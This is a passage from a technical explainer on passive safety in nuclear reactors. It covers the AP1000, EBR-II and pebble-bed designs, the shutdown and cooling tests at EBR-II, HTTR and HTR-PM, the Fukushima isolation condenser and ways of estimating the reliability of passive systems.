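5. At about six hours, valves open beneath another tank on the roof. Its water runs down the outside of the steel containment shell and evaporates, while air rises through the gap between the steel and the surrounding building.
6. Inside the shell, the steam condenses on the cooled steel. A gutter catches the water and returns it to the tank.

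Estimates of when the water starts to boil differ. *Passive Core Cooling System*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual, gives a time of about two hours. Different assumptions about the water's starting temperature or the amount of decay heat could explain the difference, but neither document discusses it.

In the design the manual describes, nothing mechanical has to keep running after each valve has moved once. The valves on the heat exchanger open on a control signal, and they also open if their compressed air fails. The gutter normally drains into the sump at the bottom of the containment. When the heat exchanger starts, valves close that drain and the water overflows back into the tank instead. Batteries power the instruments and the few valves that need a signal.

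The AP1000's grace period is 72 hours, limited by the water supply in its roof tank. Water inside the containment recirculates, but the water on the outside of the shell evaporates. The National Research Council describes a roof tank with a three-day supply on the AP-600, a smaller forerunner. After 72 hours, the AP1000's operators start small generators and pump more water to the roof. Westinghouse's *Nuclear Safety* claims that the passive systems can cool the core "indefinitely" with no operator action, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own timeline.

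A leak requires a different response, because the reactor loses the water that the heat exchanger needs. The AP1000 has four sources of replacement water, which come into use in turn as the pressure falls. Two core makeup tanks, full of cold borated water, stand slightly above the reactor's pipes and share its pressure. When their outlet valves open, the cold water sinks into the reactor and hot water from the reactor replaces it in the tanks. If the leak is large enough to let steam into the connecting pipes, steam replaces the water in the tanks instead, and the flow speeds up. Once the pressure has dropped, two accumulators supply a much larger flow for several minutes.

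The third source is the same in-containment tank that cools the heat exchanger. It holds enough water to inject for much longer, but it relies on gravity, and a few metres of water cannot overcome the pressure of a working reactor. The plant therefore has to lower the reactor's pressure first. As the core makeup tanks drain, a series of valves opens and vents the reactor into the containment. The last stage uses squib valves, which open with small explosive charges and cannot close again. Opening them by mistake would make an intact reactor leak coolant, so the designers require signals from two separate logic cabinets.

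Eventually the spilled water floods the lower containment to a level above the reactor's injection lines and flows back in through screens that keep out debris. This can begin within hours if an injection line has broken, but may take days if the plant has vented its pressure without any pipe breaking. The flooded containment is the fourth source of water. The core keeps boiling this water, and the steam condenses on the cooled shell and drains back.

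Stopping the reaction also partly depends on the passive equipment. Water in a pressurised-water reactor slows neutrons, and it does so less effectively when hot, so the reaction weakens as the reactor heats up. Conversely, if a steam pipe breaks, the escaping steam cools the reactor and its reactivity rises. If one control rod is stuck out of the core, the chain reaction may then restart even after the other rods have shut it down. Boron from the core makeup tanks stops it again.

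The AP1000's passive safety systems mainly remove heat. The design covers blackouts, loss of feedwater and breaks in pipes up to the largest in the reactor's circuit, even if one other piece of equipment also fails. The plant also has ordinary pumps, which start first if they have power, so the plant does not have to use its passive systems for minor faults. In a severe accident, water from the in-containment tank can also flood the space around the reactor vessel and cool the vessel from outside, but operators must open the valves.

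### The metal-fuelled sodium reactor

EBR-II demonstrated a way to stop the chain reaction without using control rods. It produced 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. Its core, pumps and heat exchanger sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. Its fuel was a metal, a uranium alloy in thin steel-clad pins, whereas most power reactors use uranium oxide, a ceramic.

The reactor had no moderator to slow its neutrons. Fast neutrons travel a long way between collisions, so a core that expands slightly loses noticeably more of them through its surface. If the pumps fail and the control rods stay where they are, the sodium moves through the core more slowly and leaves it hotter. The sodium and the surrounding steel expand, more neutrons escape, and k falls below 1. Power drops until it roughly matches the heat that the small flow from natural circulation can carry away.

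In a second accident, the pumps keep running but the steam plant is cut off, so the heat stays in the pool. Warmer sodium then enters the core from below and heats the grid that supports the fuel assemblies. The grid expands and spreads the assemblies apart, and the reaction again dies down.

How far the temperature has to rise depends on a quantity that Planchon and colleagues call the power reactivity decrement. This is the reactivity that the reactor loses as it warms up from zero to full power. The reactor regains it when the power falls and the fuel cools, so the hotter sodium has to cancel it before the reactor can shut down. At EBR-II the decrement was 0.30 dollars. (A dollar is a unit of reactivity. At one dollar, the chain reaction can grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons from fission products, and power can surge in a fraction of a second.) Each degree Fahrenheit of extra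 temperature at the core's inlet removed 0.004 dollars. The necessary rise was therefore

0.30 ÷ 0.004 = 75 °F, or about 42 °C

This small figure depends on the metal fuel. Metal conducts heat well, so at full power the inside of a fuel pin is not much hotter than the sodium outside it, and little reactivity returns when the power falls. Oxide conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter. It also has a stronger Doppler effect, in which hot uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting. This usually helps safety by restraining power surges, but it is a hindrance here. As the power drops, the oxide cools by hundreds of degrees, which adds reactivity, and the sodium has to become much hotter to compensate. Planchon and colleagues expected metal-fuelled reactors of all sizes to behave well in these accidents, and oxide-fuelled ones much less so.

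Loss of pumping is the harder of the two accidents because it happens faster. If the flow stops before the power has fallen, the fuel briefly overheats, so the pumps need enough inertia to slow down gradually. In calculations made before the tests for a loss of flow from full power, the hottest cladding reached up to 672 °C when the pumps took 300 seconds to stop. When they took 95 seconds, it reached 802 °C, even with a small auxiliary pump running on a battery. Designers of a larger plant can choose heavier rotating parts so that the pumps take longer to stop.

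After the reaction has died down, the sodium pool absorbs the decay heat, and shutdown coolers transfer it to the outside air. The reactor shuts down and cools itself passively only in accidents that leave the core with too little cooling. If a motor drives a control rod out of the core by mistake, this can add more reactivity than expansion removes. To rule this out during the loss-of-flow tests, the engineers cut the power to the rod-drive motors but left the scram available.

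Shutdown by expansion also lasts only while the reactor stays hot. If the sodium cools, the core shrinks and the reaction can resume. Operators still need the rods to bring the reactor to a cold, permanently safe state.

### The pebble-bed gas reactor

The HTR-PM has two modules of 250 MW thermal each, cooled by helium and moderated by graphite. Helium enters each core at 250 °C and leaves at 750 °C, much hotter than the water in a light-water reactor, which stays below about 330 °C. The reactor can still cool itself because its fuel can withstand even higher temperatures.

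Each ball of fuel is 60 millimetres across. The inner 50 millimetres contain 10,000 to 20,000 coated particles in graphite, surrounded by a 5-millimetre shell without fuel. Each particle is about a millimetre wide and has a kernel of uranium dioxide coated with successive layers of porous carbon, dense carbon, silicon carbide and dense carbon again. The porous layer leaves room for gases from fission, and the dense layers keep the fission products in. The Chinese engineers report that the coating has proved effective at temperatures up to 1,620 °C.

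If the helium blowers stop, the core heats up. Hotter uranium absorbs more neutrons through the Doppler effect, so reactivity falls and fission power drops to a very low level, even if the control rods remain outside the core. The pebble bed uses oxide fuel, which was a disadvantage in the sodium reactor. The pebble bed tolerates this because its core can heat up by hundreds of degrees above its normal temperature before reaching its limit.

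The decay heat then spreads from ball to ball by contact and radiation. It passes through the surrounding graphite to the steel wall of the reactor vessel, crosses the gap outside the wall and reaches a cooling system in the reactor cavity. At first the core produces more heat than it loses, and the large mass of graphite absorbs the difference. The temperature starts to fall once the decay heat has declined below the rate of heat loss.

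Each ball gives off little heat after shutdown. If the balls fill about 60% of the core's volume, there are roughly 400,000 of them, each producing about 600 watts at full power. An hour after shutdown, each one produces about 6 watts.

If a pipe breaks and the helium escapes, heat can still move out through the pebble bed's solid core, and GRS reports that simple calculations show this is sufficient for cooling. A water-cooled reactor needs its water to stay in the core or be replaced. The pebble bed therefore controls its reaction and removes heat passively after a loss of forced cooling or a loss of coolant. Water entering from a broken steam generator tube remains a separate accident. Like the sodium reactor, the pebble bed still needs rods to keep the core shut down once it cools.

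For the third safety function, confinement, the HTR-PM relies mainly on the coated particles and lacks the pressure-tight containment of a light-water reactor. Early in an accident that opens the helium circuit, gas carrying small quantities of fission products may leave the building through filters. GRS notes that licensing authorities therefore cannot simply apply rules written for water-cooled plants, because those rules treat the containment building as a real barrier. Power Magazine gives a figure of 12,000 particles per ball, or about five billion in each core. Confinement depends on how few of them have defects.

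### From "nothing moves" to "passive after an active start"

The three designs are passive to different degrees. Any safety device, as the IAEA points out, needs something to start it, something to supply the force that changes its state, and something to keep it working afterwards. The IAEA's four categories of passive system differ in what moves and in how the action starts:

| Category | What it permits | Examples |
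|---|---|---|
| A | No moving parts, no moving fluid | Fuel cladding; a core that cools only by conduction and radiation |
| B | Moving fluid | Air rising past a warm containment wall |
| C | Moving fluid and moving parts | Accumulators with check valves; spring-loaded relief valves |
| D | An outside signal to start the process | Rods that fall after an electronic trip; gravity-fed tanks with battery-powered valves |

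Categories A to C allow no outside signal or power. Category D requires that the energy come from a store such as a battery or a raised tank, that the starting valves act only once, and that no person start the system. Gravity moves the water that floods the space around the AP1000's reactor vessel, but an operator starts the flow, so this system falls outside all four categories.

The IAEA assigned categories to the types of equipment in water-cooled plants. Its criteria give the following results for all four reactors:

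| Reactor | Stopping the reaction | Removing the heat |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional pressurised-water reactor | Falling rods (D) | Accumulators (C); the rest mostly active |
| AP1000 | Falling rods (D); borated water from the core makeup tanks (D) | Airflow over the shell (B); accumulators (C); heat exchanger, gravity-fed injection, recirculation and roof water (D) |
| EBR-II | Thermal expansion (A) | Natural circulation of sodium (B); air dampers on the shutdown coolers (C or D) |
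| HTR-PM | Temperature feedback (A) | Conduction and radiation to the vessel wall (A); natural circulation beyond it (B) |

Some of these placements are debatable. The IAEA does not count unavoidable thermal expansion as movement, which puts EBR-II's shutdown in category A. But moving sodium carries the heat that causes the expansion, so a strict reader could choose B. The dampers belong in C if the sodium's heat opens them directly and in D if a control signal does. A coasting pump fits the categories poorly because it is ordinary machinery that keeps turning on its own momentum.

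A system in a higher category is not necessarily better. Fuel cladding is in category A, yet it is among the first things to fail when a core overheats. Control rods are in category D, but their action is simple, quick and forceful, and expansion cannot match it if a reactor suddenly gains reactivity. The IAEA also points out that operators can adjust active systems precisely, which may be especially useful during an accident. An operator can throttle a pump, but has little control over how fast water circulates by its own weight. The forces that drive natural circulation are also weak, so a passive system needs careful design and analysis to show that the water will flow as intended.

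## What have shutdown and cooling tests on real reactors shown?

Engineers have tested passive protection on working reactors by switching off the equipment that normally stops the reaction or cools the core. At EBR-II in Idaho, and later at HTTR, a gas-cooled reactor in Japan, the core lost its normal cooling at full power and the control rods did not move. The chain reaction died down by itself in both reactors, although in HTTR it resumed at a low level after about 14 hours. At the much larger HTR-PM in China, the control rods went into the core, so the tests covered only the removal of decay heat. None of the three reactors lost its coolant during these tests.

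### EBR-II: stopping the pumps

EBR-II's engineers worked up to the hardest tests in steps. They had studied natural circulation in the reactor since 1974, and in the mid-1980s they began to raise and lower the sodium flow by 30% to see how the power responded. As they expected, the power tended to follow the flow, which limited temperature changes in the sodium leaving the core. They also ran 19 tests in which they stopped the pumps without a scram. The first six, in May 1985, started from 16.7% power. The programme ended on 3 April 1986 with two tests from full power, a loss of flow and a loss of heat sink.

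For a loss-of-flow test from high power, the engineers bypassed the scrams that normally respond to low flow or overheated sodium, then switched off the pumps. Planchon and colleagues give a predicted peak temperature for the fuel cladding in each test, with an allowance for uncertainty. Five of the tests show what that temperature depended on:

| Test | Starting power | Time for pumps to stop | Small auxiliary pump | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
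|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 100% | 600 s | Off | 604 °C |
| 39 | 100% | 300 s | Off | 672 °C |
| 43 | 70% | 95 s | On battery | 713 °C |
| 44 | 90% | 95 s | On battery | 774 °C |
| 45 | 100% | 95 s | On battery | 802 °C |

Tests 37 and 39 differed only in how long the pumps took to stop, and halving that time raised the temperature by 68 °C. Test 39 imitated a future plant with heavier pumps. An electronic controller slowed the pumps along a preset curve, so its 300-second stopping time was set by the experiment's design rather than by EBR-II's own machinery.

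Test 45 imitated a station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating current. The engineers cut the power and let the pumps run down, but they had first changed the controls so that each pump stayed connected to its motor-generator set. The momentum of the set kept the pump turning for longer. (Planchon and colleagues list the starting power of this test as 100%, but give 95% where they discuss the results.)

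The normal cladding limit for disturbances that operators expect during a plant's life was 715 °C. Test 39 stayed below it, but the prediction for test 45 was 87 °C above it, so the engineers had to justify a higher limit. They heated fuel samples in furnaces to work out how long the cladding could survive at each temperature. To check this, they ran a fuel assembly in the reactor at a constant high temperature until it failed. The cladding split above the core and released some fission gas without further damage, and the assembly lasted longer than they had expected from the furnace data. The blackout test therefore met a limit that the engineers had raised for it, though they had good experimental evidence for raising it.

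The sodium temperatures measured near the top of the core agreed well with the predictions, and no damage to the core or the plant was found. After the initial peak, the sodium leaving the core tended to return to its normal operating temperature. This is good evidence that expansion can shut down a metal-fuelled core when its pumps slow gradually. The cladding temperatures came from calculations.

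The engineers backed up that mechanism with a special scram that high temperatures in an instrumented fuel assembly would trigger. In the tests with the smallest margins, a second circuit compared the pumps' speed with the planned curve and would have dropped a control rod if the pumps slowed too fast. These precautions mattered because calculations showed that EBR-II would have needed a scram to keep its temperatures within limits after a rapid loss of flow from high power.

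The engineers also switched off the control-rod motors, since a rod pulled out by mistake could have raised power more than the expansion could offset. The normal protection against this would not have worked once power and flow were low. The special temperature scram might have worked, but it was simpler to make the mistake impossible.

### EBR-II: cutting off the steam plant

For the second test on 3 April, the engineers left the main pumps running and stopped the secondary sodium loop, which carries heat from the pool to the steam plant. They reversed the voltage on the loop's electromagnetic pump to prevent even natural circulation of the sodium. They also kept the dampers on the shutdown coolers closed, although these would normally open once the pool passed 332 °C.

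The reactor had shut down by the time the sodium entering the core had warmed by about 42 °C. The temperature at the top of the core fell throughout. The engineers could leave the normal scrams active because the reactor moved away from the limits that would trigger them. Stopping the loop completely covered the worst case for a group of related faults, including failed feedwater pumps and stuck valves in the steam plant.

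Planchon and colleagues said they had proved inherent safety by experiment without risking serious damage to a reactor, which critics had said was impossible. They also said that the effects of small changes in flow and inlet temperature had reliably predicted the full-power results, so the owner of a new reactor could check its behaviour with similarly mild tests. They left accidents that begin with a surge in power to future experiments.

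EBR-II was small, and a larger core does not necessarily behave as well. *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (Lucoff, 1987) describes 13 loss-of-flow tests without scram at a 400 MW sodium-cooled reactor in Washington State. Engineers added gas expansion modules to the reactor. These are gas-filled pipes at the edge of the core, closed at the top and open at the bottom. While the pumps run, their pressure pushes sodium up the pipes and compresses the gas. When the pumps stop, the gas expands and pushes the sodium down, and more neutrons escape through the emptied pipes. The modules need no signal or power, but they are an extra device, so the tests are better evidence for expansion assisted by the modules than for what a large core can do by itself.

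### HTTR: a full-power test without the rods

The High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) is a 30 MW research reactor that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) operates at Oarai. Like the HTR-PM, it uses helium, graphite and coated fuel particles, but its fuel sits in hexagonal graphite blocks instead of balls.

JAEA first tested a kind of accident that EBR-II's engineers had excluded, in which control rods are pulled out of the core. Between 2002 and 2006, operators withdrew the central pair of rods by up to 40 millimetres, with the reactor initially at 30% to 80% power. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the power rose, peaked and settled somewhat above its starting level as the hotter core cancelled the added reactivity. Pulling the rods faster gave a higher peak, because the graphite took time to warm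 up. In one test, the power rose from 15.2 MW to a maximum of 16.7 MW, according to JAEA's *Safety Analysis of Prismatic* (2026). These were mild versions of the accident, because HTTR has 16 pairs of rods and the operators cut the power to the motors of the other 15.

The loss-of-cooling tests took much longer to complete. Organisations from seven countries shared the cost through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and OECD NEA's *LOFC* lists the three runs:

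| Date | Starting power | Helium circulators | Cooling panels around the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 9 MW | Stopped | Running |
| January 2022 | 9 MW | Stopped | Stopped |
| March 2024 | 30 MW | Stopped | Running |

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, HTTR did not restart until July 2021, following a review against Japan's new safety rules.

For the full-power run, the operators put the reactor into a special test mode that locked the control rods in their operating positions, prevented anyone from restarting the circulators, and delayed for 17 hours the scrams triggered by low helium flow. They then stopped all three circulators. JAEA's *Success of Safety Demonstration Test in HTTR* (2024) dates the run to 27 and 28 March, while Nagasumi and colleagues put it a day later. The earlier dates are more likely, since JAEA announced the result on 28 March.

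As the core warmed up, its reactivity dropped, and within about 13 minutes the power was below 1%. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) describes the power as nearly zero after 15 minutes. The power stayed that low for hours while heat moved out through the graphite and the vessel wall.

After about 14 hours the chain reaction started again, partly because the core had cooled, which restored some of the reactivity it had lost. Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons and has a half-life of about nine hours, had also been decaying, which left more neutrons to split uranium. Power climbed to about 2.5%, then the extra heat reduced it, and it settled near 1.2%, or 0.36 MW. The operators ended the run with a manual scram after 16.5 hours.

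A reactor in this state still runs at low power, so it has not shut down in the ordinary sense. Its temperature holds the reaction in check, and it can stay at that power only as long as something removes the heat. In HTTR, heat passed from the vessel wall, at 300 to 350 °C, to water-cooled panels at 20 to 40 °C, which removed about 0.7 MW. By the Way–Wigner approximation, decay heat after 16 hours would be at most about 0.15 MW, so the core produced roughly 0.5 MW in total and was still cooling slowly when the run ended.

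JAEA estimates that the fuel was at about 800 °C once the power had settled, well below the design limit of 1,600 °C. This temperature was calculated rather than measured in the fuel. Calculations made before the run were close but not exact, as they predicted that the power would settle below 1%.

Nagasumi and colleagues explain that JAEA also based the 17-hour limit on a calculation, choosing it to keep the fuel below 1,495 °C, the limit for normal operation. The same analysis allowed for the core to warm slowly after that, but never above 1,600 °C. The measured heat balance suggests such warming was unlikely under the conditions of the run, but the monitoring was too short to rule it out.

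JAEA describes the reactor as able to cool down without "forced cooling". No machine pushed helium through the core in the tests, but pumps kept water flowing through the panels around the vessel in every run except the one in 2022, at 9 MW. In that run, the reactor behaved much as it had with the pumps on, and the concrete around the vessel warmed by 3 °C. This is encouraging for the lower power, but a run from 30 MW leaves more than three times as much decay heat to remove.

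### HTR-PM: decay heat at commercial scale

The Chinese tests examined whether passive cooling works in larger reactors. Earlier demonstrations had used reactors of no more than 45 MW, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*. Heat escapes less easily from a wide core, so passive cooling that works in a small reactor may not work in a large one.

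Engineers from Tsinghua University ran the same test on each of the HTR-PM's two modules, one in August 2023 and the other in September. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, dates the first test to 23 August, while a notice from Tsinghua University dates it to 13 August. Both date the second test to 1 September.

Each module was producing 200 MW of heat when the engineers switched off its power supply. The helium blowers and feedwater pumps stopped, and the engineers isolated the steam generators so that they could not remove heat. The loss of power triggered a scram, which inserted the shutdown rods. The cooling system in the reactor cavity worked without power. A popular account, IFLScience's *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor*, reports that temperatures were stable within 35 hours.

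The tests started at 200 MW, four-fifths of the 250 MW that GRS gives as each module's rating. Power Magazine gives the rating as 200 MW, which would make these full-power tests. If GRS is right, a module running at its full rating would have about a quarter more decay heat to lose than in the tests. That does not make failure likely, given how much heat the fuel can withstand, but the result at full rating would still rest on calculation.

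The rods and the rising temperature both reduced the reactivity, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of temperature. HTTR provides better evidence of that effect, but its core is different and much smaller.

Dong calls the experiments "loss-of-coolant tests", but the title of the paper he cites correctly uses "loss-of-cooling". The helium stopped circulating but stayed in the reactor, and the engineers controlled its pressure to protect the equipment. A loss of coolant is a harder test because it removes the pressurized helium, which otherwise spreads some heat through the core by natural convection. For that accident, the evidence is still the simple calculations that GRS cites.

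After a scram from 200 MW, with its helium in place, each module shed its decay heat without powered cooling. This result is valuable, but it is narrower than what Dong claims, which is the first confirmation that inherently safe reactors exist at commercial scale.

### Which accidents did the tests cover?

The main tests at the three sites removed different parts of the reactors' protection:

| | EBR-II, 1986 | HTTR, 2024 | HTR-PM, 2023 |
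|---|---|---|---|
| Starting power | 62.5 MW (full) | 30 MW (full) | 200 MW (80% of rating) |
| Cooling lost | Pumps in one test, path to the steam plant in the other | Helium circulators | Helium blowers and steam generators |
| Control rods | Did not move, scram available | Did not move until the end | Went in |
| Powered cooling that remained | Battery pump in the blackout test, main pumps in the heat-sink test | Water panels around the vessel | None |
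| Coolant | Stayed in place | Stayed in place | Stayed in place |

Among the gas-reactor tests covered here, only HTTR's 2022 run combined the loss of the control rods, the circulators and the vessel cooling, and it began at 9 MW. Only a calculation can connect HTTR's shutdown results with the HTR-PM's cooling results, because an HTR-PM module has about eight times HTTR's power and a higher power density.

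Engineers use data from these tests to check their computer programs. Sumner, of Argonne National Laboratory, describes an IAEA project in which 19 organisations from 11 countries modelled two of the EBR-II tests, including the most severe loss of flow without scram. A similar comparison for one of the HTTR runs is due to continue until March 2027. If a program reproduces a test well, that is a good reason to trust it more for similar accidents, but a weaker reason for accidents that involve different physics.

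A few successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A cooling system that failed one time in four would still pass two tests in a row more than half the time. The experiments established that the physical mechanisms work when the equipment is in order. The staff had prepared for months or years, the reactors were intact, and no fire or earthquake had damaged the structures through which the heat had to escape.

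The tests did not include large, sudden additions of reactivity. The EBR-II engineers prevented them by switching off the rod motors, and HTTR's operators moved one pair of rods by only a few centimetres. No test let air or water into a gas-cooled core.

The largest gap is that none of these tests covered a broken pipe, since all three reactors kept their coolant. JAEA has since studied a possible break in HTTR's main helium pipe, but without opening the pipe. JAEA's *Operation, Test, Research and Development of the High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor* reports that staff measured the radioactive iodine that had settled inside the pipework and that a real break might release.

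## How can passive protection fail?

The IAEA warned in 1991 that a passive system is not automatically reliable and may be inadequate for its task. A passive cooler may fail to start because a valve stays shut, or it may start but remove too little heat. It may also work as intended while the reactor suffers an accident that cooling alone cannot prevent, such as air leaking onto hot graphite.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

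Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, A and B, which could cool the reactor without a pump. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes submerged in a tank of water, condensed, and flowed back to the reactor by gravity. The water in the tank boiled, and its steam escaped into the open air. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017) reports that the condensers could run for about eight hours without alternating current or extra water. The minimum in Japanese guidance was only 30 minutes.

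Each condenser had four motorised valves. The two inside the containment needed alternating current from the grid or the diesel generators, and the two outside ran on batteries. Three were normally open. Opening the fourth, on the pipe back to the reactor, started the cooling.

These pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so a break could have drained the reactor and released radioactivity. A detection circuit therefore closed all four valves if it sensed a break or lost its own battery power, because without power it could not sense one. This setting was fail-safe against a broken pipe, but in a total power failure it shut off the only cooling that needed no pump.

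On 11 March 2011, events ran as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | An earthquake strikes, the reactor scrams and the grid supply fails |
| 14:52 | Both condensers start automatically |
| 15:03 | Operators stop both, because the reactor is cooling faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour |
| 15:17–15:34 | Operators start and stop condenser A three times, leaving it off |
| 15:37 | The tsunami stops the generators; battery power fails then or within minutes |
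| 18:18 | With some battery power back, operators open the outer valves of condenser A |
| 18:25 | Operators close its return valve again |
| 18:50 | Core damage begins, by the plant owner's later estimate |
| 21:30 | Operators reopen the return valve |
| 23:50 | The site's emergency centre fully understands that the condenser is not working |

The power failure left the control room without lights, instruments or valve controls. The National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts that the operators at first assumed the condenser was working, although they had switched it off three minutes before the generators stopped. When some battery power returned, the indicators showed both outer valves of condenser A shut. One of them should normally have been open, so the operators suspected that all four had closed automatically. They opened the two they could control,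 hoping the inner pair had not closed completely.

The operators heard steam, saw a plume and told the emergency centre that the condenser was working. Seven minutes later they shut the return valve without telling the centre. The Science Council says the operator could not confirm that the condenser was working, while the National Research Council considers the reason for closing the valve unclear. By about 18:30 the operators were convinced that the condenser had failed and that they would have to inject water.

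The emergency centre's mistaken belief probably delayed the response. A fire pump was ready by 20:50, but the reactor's pressure was too high for it. The operators asked for batteries to open the relief valves, but the person who took the request did not grasp its urgency. A gauge reading at 21:19, probably wrong, put the water 200 millimetres above the fuel. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had doubted early on that the cooling was working, and at about 17:10 he ordered preparations for other water supplies. Even so, fresh water reached the reactor only early the next morning, when the fuel was already damaged.

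The plant's owner, TEPCO, told the Science Council that it had no manual and no training for the loss of both alternating current and batteries. Its staff had tested the condenser's valves one at a time to keep steam from flowing through. The tests therefore never produced the plume that operators looked for during the accident when they tried to judge whether the condenser was working.

### Which valve setting would have helped?

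Investigators disagree about how much the fail-safe circuit contributed. The inner valves need alternating current for the 20 to 30 seconds they take to close, so the circuit could have shut them only if it lost its battery supply while the generators were still running. The National Research Council infers that this happened and that the valves closed most of the way. After the accident, condenser A's tank was still 65% full, compared with the usual 80%, so it had removed little heat. But the Council's account also puts the loss of alternating current nine minutes before the loss of the batteries. That timeline is consistent with its inference only if the circuit's own battery supply failed well before the other batteries.

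Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority examined the dispute in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) and found the proposed order of failures possible but hard to confirm. It could not establish the position of condenser A's inner valves, and judged that condenser B's had stayed open. An analysis cited by the Science Council suggests that connecting a portable battery to condenser B's two outer valves might have started the condenser.

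In a "fail-as-is" design, valves stay where they are when power fails. With this design, condenser A would have stayed off until someone opened the return valve, because the operators had shut the condenser at 15:34, according to the Science Council's chronology. This weakens the Council's argument that the design would have kept the condenser running for about eight hours. The design would have helped at 18:18, when opening the return valve could have restored full cooling about half an hour before the estimated start of core damage.

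Unit 2 had fail-as-is valves on a pump that ran on the reactor's own steam. The pump had stopped automatically at 15:28, and an operator restarted it at 15:39, two minutes before the power failed. It then ran for about 70 hours. If the operator had been three minutes slower, the same design would have kept the pump off. The turbine-driven pump outlasted a condenser that had no pump, largely because of the positions their valves happened to be in when the power failed.

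In the AP1000, the valves on the passive heat exchanger open when their compressed air fails. This is safer than it would have been at Fukushima because the AP1000's heat exchanger is inside the containment, so water from a broken pipe spills into the building meant to hold it.

A starting valve also limits how much reliability a designer gains by removing the pump, according to a 1994 comparison cited in *Comparative Assessment of Passive and Active Systems* (Burgazzi, 2016). If the valve fails to open 1 time in 1,000 and the pump fails equally often, a system that needs both fails about 2 times in 1,000. Removing the pump halves that risk, but the valve's 1-in-1,000 risk remains, however dependable gravity is.

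### How weak are the natural forces?

Natural circulation works because a column of cold water weighs more than an equally tall column of hot water. The pressure that drives the flow is

Δp = Δρ × g × h

where Δρ is the difference in density, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the columns. With a difference of 50 kg/m³ over 10 metres, this gives

50 × 9.81 × 10 ≈ 4,900 pascals

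or about 5 kilopascals (kPa), the pressure under half a metre of water. A pump that can lift water 50 metres produces about 490 kPa, a hundred times as much. In the same pipes, where friction grows roughly with the square of the flow, the pump would drive about ten times as much water. An engineer can therefore give a pumped loop plenty of spare flow, while a natural loop needs wider pipes, more height or a larger heat exchanger.

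Small faults matter more when the driving pressure is low. If gas collects in the descending pipe and displaces half a metre of cold water, it cancels the 5 kPa driving pressure and the flow stops. The same pocket would offset only about 1% of the pump's pressure.

Natural circulation partly corrects itself. If deposits narrow the pipes, the water moves more slowly and picks up more heat on each trip, which increases the density difference that drives the flow. For a loop full of liquid water carrying a fixed amount of heat, the flow varies as the cube root of the ratio of heat to resistance, so doubling the resistance cuts the flow by 21% and raises the temperature difference by 26%. Whether the reactor can tolerate the higher temperature depends on the margin its designers left.

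### Functional failure

Burgazzi uses the term "functional failure" for cases where a passive system does not do its job even though none of its parts has broken. In his example, corrosion and deposits slow the water in a cooling loop until the fuel cladding exceeds its temperature limit. Checking each valve and pipe for breakage would not reveal this problem.

The estimate treats the system like a beam under a weight. The load L might be the heat that the cooler has to remove, and the capacity C the heat that it can remove. Neither is known exactly, so each has a probability distribution, and the probability of functional failure is the chance that L exceeds C. A convenient measure of the margin is

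M = (mean of C − mean of L) / √(variance of C + variance of L)

If L and C are independent and both follow normal distributions, M determines the failure probability. Take an average load of 15 MW, roughly the decay heat of a large reactor after a day, with a standard deviation of 1 MW. Three hypothetical coolers give these results:

| Average capacity | Standard deviation of capacity | M | Chance of functional failure |
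|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 1 MW | 3.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20 MW | 2 MW | 2.2 | 1 in 80 |
| 24 MW | 2 MW | 4.0 | 1 in 35,000 |

The first two coolers have the same average capacity, but doubling the uncertainty makes failure about 60 times more likely. Adding 4 MW of capacity more than offsets this increase. A designer who cannot predict natural circulation precisely can therefore compensate by building a larger cooler.

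European researchers developed a procedure called RMPS (Reliability Methods for Passive Systems) to derive the distribution of C for real systems. Analysts build a computer model of the flow and heat transfer. They then choose the parameters that matter most, such as the slope of a pipe, heat losses, undetected leaks or the starting pressure, and give each a probability distribution. They run the model many times with values drawn from these distributions and count how often the system misses its target. Estimating a failure chance of 1 in 5,000 well by simple counting takes tens of thousands of runs, so analysts may use a simplified model to save time.

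The weak point is the choice of distributions. Operating data are scarce, so analysts often ask experts, and the result depends on which experts they ask and how. Passive systems are also hard to represent in ordinary event trees, which allow only success or failure at each branch. A natural-circulation loop may deliver 70% of its intended flow, and whether that is enough can depend on when in the accident the shortfall occurs.

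Burgazzi points out that an accident sequence that looks harmless in a best-estimate calculation may lead to core damage once the analyst includes these uncertainties. An estimate of core damage frequency that omits functional failure can therefore be too low, even if it uses the right failure rate for every valve and pipe.

### The AP1000's condensate

Engineers corrected a capacity problem in the AP1000's design before any plant of that type entered service. In a blackout, steam condenses on the steel containment wall, and gutters should return the water to the heat exchanger's tank. But some of the water can drip from the steel or run off at an obstacle and end up elsewhere in the building.

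Decay heat could boil away roughly 1,700 tonnes of water in three days, so the tank would lose up to 170 tonnes for every tenth of the steam that did not return. The falling water level would uncover the heat exchanger's tubes, and the exchanger could not cool the reactor for as long as intended. The core would not necessarily melt, because the plant could still vent its pressure and inject water by gravity.

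When the NRC (2006) certified the AP1000, it rejected a public comment that the design relied too much on passive systems. Eight years later, companies planning to build the reactor were asking to change how it returned condensate. Duke Energy's *AP1000 DCD Tier 2 Licensing Basis Document* (2014) proposed wording that tied the heat exchanger's extended operation to an explicit assumption about the condensate. *Departures and Exemption Requests*, part of the application for the company's Levy plant in Florida, describes the change as the "addition of downspouts", which are pipes that carry water down.

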